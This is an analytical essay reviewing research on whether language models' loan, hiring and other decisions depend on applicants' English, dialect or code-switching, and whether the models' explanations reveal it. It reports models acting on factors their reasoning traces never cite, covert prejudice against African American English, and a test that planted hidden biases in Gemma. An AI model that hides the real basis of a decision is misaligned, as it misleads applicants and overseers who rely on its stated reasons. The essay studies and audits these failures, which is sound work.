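If a lender using Gemma 3 12B received 1,000 applications with errors as frequent as those in the experiment, it would approve about 35 fewer than if the same people had written flawlessly. The difference would be 48 with Gemma 3 27B and 21 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are net figures, so the number of people whose result depends on their English could be higher. Someone who makes only occasional mistakes would presumably face a smaller risk.

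### Did the rewriting change only the English?

The added "family" in the vacation example illustrates a general weakness of the method. When a model rewrites a text to be more formal, it may also make the applicant sound more responsible or add a helpful detail. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs for each factor on a five-point scale. They kept a factor only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. For loans, this removed 39 of 191 factors. One of the researchers also rated 75 pairs across all three of the tasks they studied, and came within one point of the model's rating 80% of the time. One point can separate a passing score from a failing one, so this check is fairly loose. A factor can also pass with up to a quarter of its pairs confounded.

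The instructions for rewriting loan applications told the model to preserve grammaticality, even though it was supposed to add grammatical errors. The errors may therefore vary a lot from one application to the next. They may also differ from the errors made by real people whose first language is Mandarin or Yoruba.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) gives some idea of how often rewriting a text changes its facts. Two models rewrote real consumer complaints about US financial companies, each in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and places, with instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One found a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same rewrites. These rates are high enough to be a concern when the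 effect under study is itself 2 to 5 percentage points.

However, such changes do not seem to explain most of the instability in decisions. Priest had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each complaint deserved money. In the sample the models had checked, two versions of the same complaint got different answers 5.0% of the time, and this fell to 4.7% after Priest excluded the rewrites with suspected changes.

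The average differences between groups were small. In the main test, no style raised or lowered the chance of getting money by more than half a percentage point. But the systems awarded money in only about one case in ten, so half a point is a relative difference of around 5%. These results are less alarming than the loan results, but Priest tested different models, and a high-school graduate's style is a subtler signal than a text full of mistakes. Priest also looked only at decisions, so the study does not show whether an explanation would have mentioned the style.

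### Other tasks, other data and legitimate reasons

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined the language factors in two other tasks, choosing job candidates to interview and admitting students to a university. The pattern seen in loan decisions appeared only in part, which suggests that a general, hidden bias against poor English does not fully explain it. In hiring, fluent English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than for loans, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Formality made no significant difference in hiring. In admissions, the model cited both English proficiency and formality so often that the researchers dropped them before testing.

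A refused job applicant with poor English would face a much larger penalty than a refused loan applicant but would probably find it in the trace, while the loan applicant would find nothing. A lender therefore cannot rely on a test that someone else ran on the same model for a different purpose.

The loan applications were synthetic, and some were implausible, such as one from a janitor who earns $156,564 a year. If a stated income seems hard to believe, a model may use the writing to judge the applicant's honesty, though it might do so less if it had payslips or a credit report. The results therefore apply best to a lender that lets a model weigh an applicant's unverified account. They offer little evidence about a lender like Meena's, which only applies a fixed limit to the figures.

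If the quality of an applicant's writing affected the decision, a notice that cites only a low credit score is unfaithful, even if writing quality is a legitimate factor. A lender might argue that it is legitimate because people who write carefully may repay carefully. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some of the factors they detect may be legitimate and leave that judgement to whoever uses their method. The lender's argument would need evidence, and it would be risky in the United States, where credit law forbids discrimination by national origin, which faulty English often indicates.

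### How reliable is the search?

The researchers repeated the whole loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The preferences for fluent English and for formal tone each appeared in four of the five runs, and none showed the opposite preference. This is decent evidence that the model really has these preferences.

In another check, on hiring, they regenerated the rewrites three times for each of nine factors. The estimated effects typically varied by less than a point, and none changed sign. But the check also shows that small effects are common. A professional email address, which the main search had not flagged, raised acceptance by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Gemini's 2.1 points for fluent English looks less remarkable in comparison, though the task and model were different.

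The researchers also built models with known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour each of 20 factors, and either to hide the preference or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always with the right direction, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly judged that the traces had cited the factor. These planted biases were much easier to find than a shift of 3 or 4 points, however, because the instruction was always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other.

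The search also depends on how accurately GPT-5-mini detects whether a trace cites a factor. Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus on 84. In most of its errors, it marked a citation where the researchers had found none, so the search would miss hidden factors more often than report false ones. The exact threshold makes little difference to the language results, because the traces cited English proficiency in 1.0% of the flipped pairs for Gemma 3 12B and formal tone in 2.4% for Gemma 3 27B, both far below the 30% threshold.

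A trace can also refer to a factor indirectly, through something associated with it. When Gemma took the casual vacation request as a sign of "poor financial prioritization", it may have been describing the tone in other words. GPT-5-mini would probably not count this as citing the tone, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can miss such proxies. Even if the phrase did refer to the tone, an applicant who read it in a notice would not think to rewrite the letter.

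### Hedged answers in job interviews

Another experiment shows more directly how models judge people by their style. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested hedging, which means using phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" to soften a statement. They cite research finding that women hedge slightly more than men in job interviews. They had seven models rate a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

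Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, a drop of about 20%. The researchers describe the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but they divide the gap by the hedged score instead of the confident one. The average hedged answer also fell below 3, the score for "meets requirements", which matters more for a candidate than the percentage. The gap ranged from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B.

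The models also decided whether each candidate should advance and gave reasons. Kharchenko and colleagues sorted the reasons for 132 of these decisions by theme. Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of 8 of the 11 confident candidates and none of the 11 who hedged. It credited 7 confident candidates with at least a basic understanding of the subject, compared with 2 who hedged.

But the answers were not always equal in content. When asked about handling several tasks at once, both candidates describe prioritising by urgency and impact and keeping track of deadlines, but only the confident one mentions task management tools. Some of the hedged answers' lower ratings may therefore have been deserved. The researchers argue that the content was equal because the models' explanations cited a lack of detail at similar rates, in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. This argument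 assumes that the explanations are accurate, which is hard to justify when they seem to confuse style with knowledge.

They also did not count how often the reasons mentioned hedging. Some reasons came close, such as one from Gemma 2 that cited a lack of assertiveness. The experiment therefore measured an effect on scores and described a difference in explanations, but did not establish that hedging was an unverbalized factor.

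A smaller test in the same work is closer to the faulty English of the loan applications. The researchers removed the articles "the", "a" and "an" from the answers, as many speakers of Korean and Slavic languages do when they write English. Four of the seven models rated the altered answers significantly differently. The researchers reported only p-values for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

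### Can a lender remove the effect?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the style. When Kharchenko and colleagues did this, the average rating gap between confident and hedged answers fell only from 0.67 to 0.60 points. Adding examples and asking the model to explain its rating reduced the average gap to 0.52, but two of the seven models ended up with a wider gap than they started with. Retraining worked better, reducing the average gap from 0.55 to 0.23 in the five models they could retrain.

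A lender could instead have one model rewrite every application in the same plain style before another decides. Priest tried this with the consumer complaints. GPT-4o-mini's preference for college-educated styles fell by 94% and its preference for high-status styles by 87%, although a smaller repeat of the test was inconclusive. For Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities instead of written answers, the same rewriting reversed two of the preferences. It also did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable, because rewriting adds another choice of wording.

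Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. At least one of the two checking models flagged a possibly important change in 6.5% of the standardised complaints. If a rewrite turned "I think I pay about $2,000" into "I pay $2,000", the lender would be relying on a certainty the applicant never expressed. A faithful notice would then report the figure as the applicant's own, and staff would need the original message to find the mistake.

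## Explanations and speakers of African American English

Rewriting an application in standard English is riskier when the original is in a dialect, because the model has to know the dialect's grammar. Suppose an applicant writes, "I been paid that car off." In African American English, a stressed "been" puts an event in the distant past, so the applicant paid off the car long ago. A model that misreads the sentence as "I've been paying that car off" would add a car loan to the applicant's debts. If the lender then refused the application, the applicant could catch the mistake only if the notice mentioned the car loan.

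### The same questions in two dialects

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in Standard American English and in African American English. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, all now several generations old. The questions were 2,850 multiple-choice items from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and 1,333 logic problems from another benchmark. Each model had to explain its reasoning in Standard English, whichever dialect the question was in, and then choose an answer.

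A language model wrote the dialect versions, following 11 grammar rules. One rule drops "are" from "We are better than before", and another turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". The researchers left out respellings such as "dat" for "that", which show pronunciation and look odd in writing.

Twelve native speakers compared sentences converted in this way with an earlier converter's output and preferred the new versions 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the criterion. Three others rated the realism of a sample at 8.0 out of 10. As a test of whether the conversion preserved meaning, GPT-4 Turbo translated 100 converted questions back into Standard English. Two people and the model then compared the results with the original questions and, on average, found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of cases.

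Some of the rest were strange. A question asking which statement about a remote procedure call is true became "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" and came back as a question about which statement is "significant". Such a question seems unlikely to appear in an exam in any dialect.

All seven models did worse in African American English in every subject area.

| Subject area | GPT-4 Turbo, Standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, African American English | Average fall, all seven models |
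| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 4 points |

Faulty conversion can't explain all of the drop in scores. If about 6% of the questions changed meaning and GPT-4 Turbo got them all wrong as a result, its score would fall by about 6 points, less than half its drop in social science. The gaps may be largest in social science and the humanities because the answers there depend more on exact wording, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. An applicant's account of their finances is probably more like those questions than like a logic problem.

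The models were also less consistent in African American English. The researchers asked each model a smaller set of questions ten times and measured how much its answers varied using entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer *i*. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.54 in Standard English and 0.90 in African American English. If the same thing happened with loan applications, the outcome for a speaker of the dialect would depend more on chance.

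A smaller experiment found hardly any gap in error rates between African American English and Standard English. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain’t Right*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2 100 factual questions and had people mark the answers. Error rates were 48%, 57% and 55% in African American English and 45%, 54% and 56% in Standard English, and none of the differences was significant. With 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a 3-point gap, but a 10-point gap would probably have shown up in at least one model.

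The conversions may account for much of the disagreement. In one of Coggins and colleagues' questions, the dialect version reads "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest toward a tipping point?", which is much closer to Standard English than "hold weight" is. Real writers also vary in how close their dialect is to Standard English, so a lender can't apply either result to all speakers of the dialect.

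West African Pidgin raised the error rate more, by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Grok-2. In a question about NASA, one model misread the exclamation "Chai" as the name of a scientist. When the models failed to interpret a question, they usually answered without indicating the failure. A lender's system that did the same would refuse an applicant when it should have requested clarification.

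### What a simpler explanation shows

The explanations in Zhou's experiment were easier to read when the question was in African American English. The researchers used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means easier text. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations averaged 40.5 for Standard English questions and 48.5 for dialect ones. The gap ranged from 4.6 points for Mistral to 11.2 for Gemma 2. An 8-point difference is noticeable but not dramatic, equivalent to cutting either one syllable from every ten or eleven words or about eight words from every sentence. The explanations were nearly the same length for both kinds of question.

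Explanations of dialect questions also had more pronouns, more words for positive feelings and more tentative words, while explanations of Standard English questions had more words expressing certainty.

None of this shows that the explanations were less faithful. The formula counts words and syllables, so it gives "You owe too much" a far better score than "Your obligations are excessive in relation to your income", although both give the same reason. A simpler explanation might leave out a detail that mattered, such as the limit the applicant exceeded. But Zhou and colleagues did not count the reasons in each explanation or test whether those reasons had produced the answer.

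The simpler style may also have innocent causes. Explanations tend to repeat words from the question, and the converted questions may have had shorter words. The models also got more of the dialect questions wrong, and explanations of wrong answers may read differently. Comparing explanations only for questions that a model answered correctly in both dialects would help rule out this second cause.

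Zhou and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of bias. That makes sense in a classroom, where one student might get a shallower lesson than another, but less sense for a refusal notice, which should be in plain language for everyone. If a lender's letters showed this pattern, people who had applied in Standard English might have the stronger complaint about readability.

Aiming only for equal readability can make explanations worse. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to keep its explanations clear and consistent across varieties of English, the readability gap shrank from 8.0 points to 2.7, but mainly because explanations for dialect questions became harder to read, falling from 48.5 to 41.2. The Standard English ones also got slightly harder. A longer prompt, which also told the model to recognise different dialects and treat their grammar as valid, reduced the accuracy gap from 10.7 points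 to 4.8. For a lender, reducing misreadings matters much more than matching readability scores.

### Judgments based on dialect alone

A language model can interpret an applicant's words correctly and still rate them lower because of their dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or their Standard English equivalents, and never mentioned race. The prompt then continued with words like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers measured how likely the model was to add adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

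For an adjective *x*, the comparison comes down to a log ratio:

*q*(*x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | dialect version) / *P*(*x* | standard version) ],

averaged over many texts. A positive value means that the model associates the adjective more with speakers of the dialect. The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid".

The dialect also affected simulated decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary criminal trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American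 English and 22.8% for Standard English.

Yet the models described African Americans much more favorably when asked about them directly. The adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those associated most strongly with the dialect were all negative. Comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor suggested that training on human feedback had made the model's statements about Black people more favorable without clearly changing its associations with the dialect.

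Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against mistakes could fully explain the prejudice against African American English. A lender that had dealt with the effect of grammatical errors in loan applications could therefore still have this problem.

The experiment shows that a lender can't rule out prejudice by asking a model what it thinks of Black applicants. It does not show that an explanation would have hidden the influence of dialect, because the models were not asked to explain their verdicts. The results also apply less directly to real refusals, because few people apply for a loan in the language of a tweet. The risk is greater where a system reads chat messages, transcripts of phone calls or recorded job interviews.

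### Newer models and other dialects

The models in that experiment are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The versions in African American English got worse ratings on nearly every trait. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps mostly widened, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters in housing and hiring, where landlords and employers often rank applicants against one another.

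The low ratings for "sophistication" may partly be a fair description of an informal tweet. A lower rating for intelligence is harder to defend when the two tweets have the same meaning.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann's result, but Hofmann's team named a race without showing any dialect, whereas these models saw the dialect with a label attached. *Aligning to What?* (2025) contradicts Hofmann's result more directly. All the models tested there gave unfavourable descriptions of African Americans even when the prompt named the race, so the polite descriptions that Hofmann's team found are not universal.

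The evidence on housing is weaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how ten open-weight models described the speakers of 260 sentences as tenants, neighbours and roommates. For tenants, African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by only about 3% but lowered that of positive ones, such as "reliable", by about 20%. The paper also compared "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue", and the shifts for dialect were only modestly larger than those for colours. It measured word probabilities, so these shifts might not change a landlord's decisions at all.

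They also tested two Nigerian varieties. In the tenant test, Nigerian Pidgin made "corrupt" 68% more likely, while Nigerian Standard English got slightly better descriptions than American Standard English. Prejudice against Nigerians in general would not produce that pattern, so the prestige of the variety seems to matter. But some of the Pidgin results look more like confusion than prejudice. For roommates, Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, by almost the same amount. In addition, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

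According to Kondapally and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that models also attach more negative traits to speakers of certain German dialects than to speakers of Standard German, even when the texts mean the same thing. A lender in Germany therefore has some reason to test its own system on regional German rather than assume the problem is specific to race in America.

### Rejections explained to people with different names

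A model might also explain the same decision differently to different people. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) opens with an illustrative example in which two equally qualified job candidates are rejected. The one with a White man's name learns that the application lacks evidence of leadership experience and that it would be worth trying again. The one with a Black woman's name gets a single sentence about not meeting the requirements. The paper's results are less clear-cut than this example.

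Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments, each in two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the decision in each scenario and had to justify it. The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, but the median difference was only 13.5, so a minority of very unequal pairs raised the average. Qwen3 32B had the largest average difference, at 74 words, and sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

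Differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, were highly significant, but the test makes that almost inevitable. Veldanda took the absolute size of each difference and tested whether it was typically above zero. Two explanations written for different names will nearly always differ by a few words, and an absolute difference can't be negative, so a model that treated every group equally would also show significant differences. The study has no comparison between two White men's names, which would have shown how much variation to expect within one group.

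Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for White people, a difference that was not significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims were 14 words shorter than those for Christians and gave one or two fewer distinct reasons, but this result came from only eight scenarios. The data show that some models explain the same decision very unevenly, but not that Black applicants get worse explanations.

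These models had not made the decisions, so their explanations could match the real reasons only if the scenario included those reasons. The same problem arises, regardless of the applicant's name, when a lender tells a model only that an application was refused and asks it to write a letter explaining why.

The experiment involved no dialect, so its results aren't evidence about dialect. Many Black Americans write to a lender in Standard English, and a name doesn't reveal how someone writes. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone, but a lender can withhold the name and add it to the finished letter. That remedy wouldn't work for a dialect that runs through the whole application, because removing the dialect would mean rewriting the application.

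### Should the notice be in the dialect?

By default, most models reply to African American English in Standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in the dialect and measured how well they predicted two continuations, one in the dialect and one in Standard English. All six predicted the Standard English one better. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose Standard English 60% of the time, though Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time.

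Training may reinforce this tendency. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user wrote in the dialect.

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones, and they wanted the choice to be theirs. None of the scenarios was an official notice, but a letter from a bank is very formal, so the preference for mainstream English probably applies there too.

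The researchers also had 228 Black Americans judge dialect text that models had written. When the prompt was suitable and included examples, the judges found the output about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026) reached a less flattering conclusion in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. They counted how often seven features of the dialect appeared in interviews and tweets by people and in imitations by three models. The table shows how often two of these features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

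| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |

The models can overuse some features of the dialect while underusing others. Llama 3 wrote "ain't" more than three times as often as people on Twitter, but used habitual "be" only a tenth as often. The invented interviews also relied on stereotypes such as absent fathers, drug dealers on the corner and basketball as an escape, and their tone was usually uplifting.

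The interview figures are less damning than they look, because the prompt asked for an African American speaker from a particular city, and only the prompt for tweets mentioned the dialect. The counts also depend on software that detects each feature. Its reported accuracy of 99% for habitual "be" is weak evidence that it works, because the feature is so rare that software that never detected it would classify 99.7% of the interview sentences correctly.

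Both results could be correct. Sandoval's judges rated how a text sounded, and their texts came from prompts that included examples. Dunlap and McCoy measured whether the grammar appeared as often as it does in real speech. A text can sound authentic even if it uses that grammar too often or too rarely, just as an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

In a refusal notice, a small grammatical error could change the reason. "You late with your payments" means that the applicant is behind now, while "You be late with your payments" means that the applicant is habitually late. An applicant might fix the first problem with one payment but need a year to fix the second. A model that adds "be" only for style could easily give the wrong reason.

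There are other reasons to prefer a standard notice. Most speakers of the dialect are used to official letters in Standard English, and a standard notice gives the lender only one text to check. A lender that sent letters in African American English without being asked would have to guess from applicants' writing that they spoke the dialect, which comes close to guessing their race. A record of such guesses could cause the lender legal trouble, since US credit law forbids racial discrimination. The applicant might also feel mocked and, having just been refused, would be unlikely to assume the lender meant well.

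One argument for writing notices in African American English is consistency. A lender that writes to Spanish speakers in Spanish accepts that people should get bad news in the language they know best, and for some people that is African American English. Always answering messages in African American English with Standard English can suggest that the applicant's own English was a mistake. A notice in the dialect might also be easier for some people to understand, which would be a reason to use it under Colorado's draft requirement to consider a recipient's "unique characteristics". Coggins and colleagues suggest that matching the user's dialect could help comprehension, but they did not test this, and only a test with real recipients could show whether it does.

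For now, the argument for a plain Standard English notice is stronger, mainly because the survey supports it and the models' grammar in the dialect is unreliable. There is also a good argument for offering the dialect to those who ask for it. A lender could pay speakers of the dialect to write its standard list of reasons once, with "be" used correctly, instead of having a model write each letter.

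## Text that mixes two languages

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer in India who writes, "mera UPI debit ho gaya lekin balance nahi aaya." UPI is India's system for instant payments between bank accounts, and the message means that the money left the account but never arrived. According to the paper, a model sometimes summarises this for the bank's English-speaking staff as "UPI transaction failed". The paper calls the message Hindi, but three of its nine words are English, so it is code-switched, like Meena's loan application.

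Staff could easily take "failed" to mean that no money moved. If the customer had asked for a refund, a system working from the summary might refuse and write, "We cannot refund this payment because it did not go through, so no money left your account." The letter is clear and convincing, and it faithfully states why the system refused, but the stated reason is false.

Banerjee and colleagues offer the message as an illustration and don't report how often the error occurs. Their experiments tested English explanations of decisions about non-English text, and each input was in a single language. The message is also vaguer than their reading of it. It doesn't include who should have received the money, so someone topping up a prepaid phone might write the same words.

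A model could go wrong with such a customer by misunderstanding the mixed message, by understanding it but reasoning or deciding differently because of the mixing, or by replying in a mixture that no bilingual person would write.

### Do models understand mixed text?

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took English tests of reading, general knowledge and logical inference and replaced some nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each sentence with gaps in place of those nouns, then filled the gaps with words from a translation of the same sentence. The researchers also put English nouns into text in the other four languages. The table gives the average accuracy of four of their eight models for English and Arabic.

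| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 35% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

Foreign nouns in English text made it harder for every model, but English nouns in Arabic text made it easier. The banking message resembles the last column because it uses "debit" and "balance" within Hindi grammar, so its English words may well have helped the model. The benefit depends on how well a model already reads the main language. The two largest models gained nothing from English nouns in German or French.

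Mohamed and colleagues expected that replacing about 20% of the words at random would do more harm than replacing nouns, since random switches break the grammar. It did about as much harm, perhaps because some of the randomly replaced words, like "the", carry little meaning.

Telling a model that the text mixes languages does not reliably help. With such an instruction, Llama 3.1 70B's score on English with Chinese nouns fell from 67% to 50%, while Qwen 2.5 72B's rose from 65% to 72%. Qwen scored only 69% on plain English, but that prompt lacked the instruction, so the instruction may have helped Qwen with the tests in general.

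None of these tests included Hindi. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn 1,000 English trivia questions into mixtures of English with 12 other languages, including Hindi. Eleven models scored about 11% lower on average on the mixed questions than on the English ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 out of 100 in English to 37.4 in the Hindi mixture, whether the Hindi was in Latin letters or in Devanagari, its usual script. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B fell from 22.3 to 17.8 in Devanagari and 14.6 in Latin letters. These questions test obscure knowledge, whereas an applicant's message contains the facts the model needs.

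Singh (2026) came closer to that situation in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, which asked three small models questions about a passage they had in front of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% correctly in English, 24% in Hindi and 24% in a Hindi-English mixture. On these figures, the difficulty is Hindi, and mixing adds nothing to it. (Singh calls a correct answer "faithful", meaning true to the passage, which is a different property from giving the real reasons for a decision.)

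The fall is suspiciously large, however, with Mistral 7B dropping from 61% to under 1%. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct English answer would fail against a Hindi reference. Some of the Hindi questions also came from a second test that the English set did not include.

### Does mixing change the decision or the reasons?

The best evidence on decisions comes from *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), which asked nine recent models what salary, raise or freelance price an Indian technology worker should expect. Each prompt named one characteristic of the worker, such as caste, religion or the size of their town, and everything else stayed the same. A native speaker wrote the Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) versions and two others checked them, which makes this text more realistic than most.

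For two people whose figures are *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ, the gap is

|*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ| / ((*S*ₐ + *S*ᵦ) / 2).

GPT-5.4 had an average gap of 19% in both English and Hinglish. DeepSeek V3.2's gap rose from 27% in English to 39% in Hinglish, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 14% to 9%. A 39% gap means that if one person gets an answer of 1,000,000 rupees, the other gets about 1,480,000. The order of the groups could also change between languages, and it did so more for religions than for urban and rural users, whom the models ranked fairly consistently.

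A lender that tested its system for religious bias only in English would therefore know little about how it treats applicants who write in Hinglish. But these gaps are between groups within each language, so they don't show whether a person gets a lower figure for asking in Hinglish, which would be closer to a refusal caused by someone's way of writing. Nair and colleagues also analysed only the figures, so the models' reasons remain unknown.

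Winata and colleagues examined their models' reasoning traces, which were in English even when most of the question was in another language. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) found more errors in the traces for mixed questions than for English ones. Unsupported claims and unjustified conclusions were among the most common errors. The increase was much smaller when the Indian languages were written in Latin letters. A faithful trace can also contain these reasoning errors.

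A model can also switch languages within its own trace when the user has written in only one. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, using maths problems written entirely in Chinese or English. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77% of its answers to the Chinese problems and in under 1% of its answers to the English ones. Some switches had an obvious use, such as avoiding ambiguity. The English word "undefined" has one meaning in mathematics, while a common Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless".

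When the researchers blocked all English words, accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The model evidently tended to switch to English even where it reasoned better in Chinese. Li and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training that rewards only a correct final answer, whatever language the steps are in.

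This finding matters to a lender that wants traces its staff can read, because forcing a model to reason in one language could change its decisions. How much is unclear, since the experiment covered only maths and the blocking itself may have hurt the model's performance. The experiment also did not test how a model treats a customer who mixes languages.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, examined more than 80,000 traces and found that accurate switching was associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. Hard problems could cause both the dense switching and the mistakes. Li and colleagues found more switching in longer traces, which harder problems tend to produce. Heavy mixing in a trace may therefore not be a reliable warning sign for an auditor.

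### Can models write a mixture that speakers accept?

Winata and colleagues also had native speakers rate the mixed questions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for accuracy against the English original. GPT-5.2 had written some with English grammar and words from the other language, and some with the other language's grammar and English words.

| Language mixed with English | Naturalness, English grammar | Naturalness, other language's grammar | Accuracy, other language's grammar |
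| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 4.38 | 4.93 | 4.88 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 3.89 | 4.54 | 4.67 |
| Urdu, own script | 2.35 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 2.47 | 4.12 | 4.66 |
| French | 1.09 | 3.22 | 4.86 |
| Toba Batak (Indonesia) | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.71 |

In every language, speakers preferred mixed questions that followed that language's grammar rather than English grammar. The models, on average, answered the versions with English grammar slightly better, so a developer who chose a style by testing it on models would choose the one speakers like least.

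The Hindi scores look good enough for a lender to try, but they come from a single rater, as do the scores for most of the other languages. For Toba Batak, the averages for naturalness and accuracy were almost identical under every method, which suggests the rater did not distinguish between the two. The texts were also short trivia questions, where a small error does less harm than in a refusal notice.

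The Hindi rater also noted that people who mix Hindi and English informally mostly do so in Latin letters, while the model often used Devanagari, and that Hinglish is less typical of formal writing. A customer who writes to a bank in Hinglish may therefore not expect a reply in it. A lender could compromise by using plain Hindi grammar and the financial terms customers use: "Aapki EMI aapki income ka 46% hai, aur hamari limit 43% hai" ("Your EMIs are 46% of your income, and our limit is 43%"). The lender would have to ask refused applicants whether they would prefer this to formal Hindi or English.

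Models should not replace human evaluators in judging mixed-language text. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) found that model judges overrate mixed Mandarin-English text written by models, and that human evaluators could still find differences between this text and spontaneous bilingual speech. Simpler automatic scores are not an adequate substitute either. Earlier research cited in *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) found that many of them correlate poorly with human judgements.

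### Artificial mixtures, scripts and spelling

Most results on understanding come from text that no bilingual person wrote. Singh could not obtain suitable natural Hinglish, so used a bilingual dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the content words in Hindi passages with English ones. Real speakers don't switch words at a fixed rate. They say "EMI" because the bank does, and keep Hindi for things they discuss at home. A dictionary might translate an ordinary Hindi word into English and leave a banking term in a Hindi form that nobody uses.

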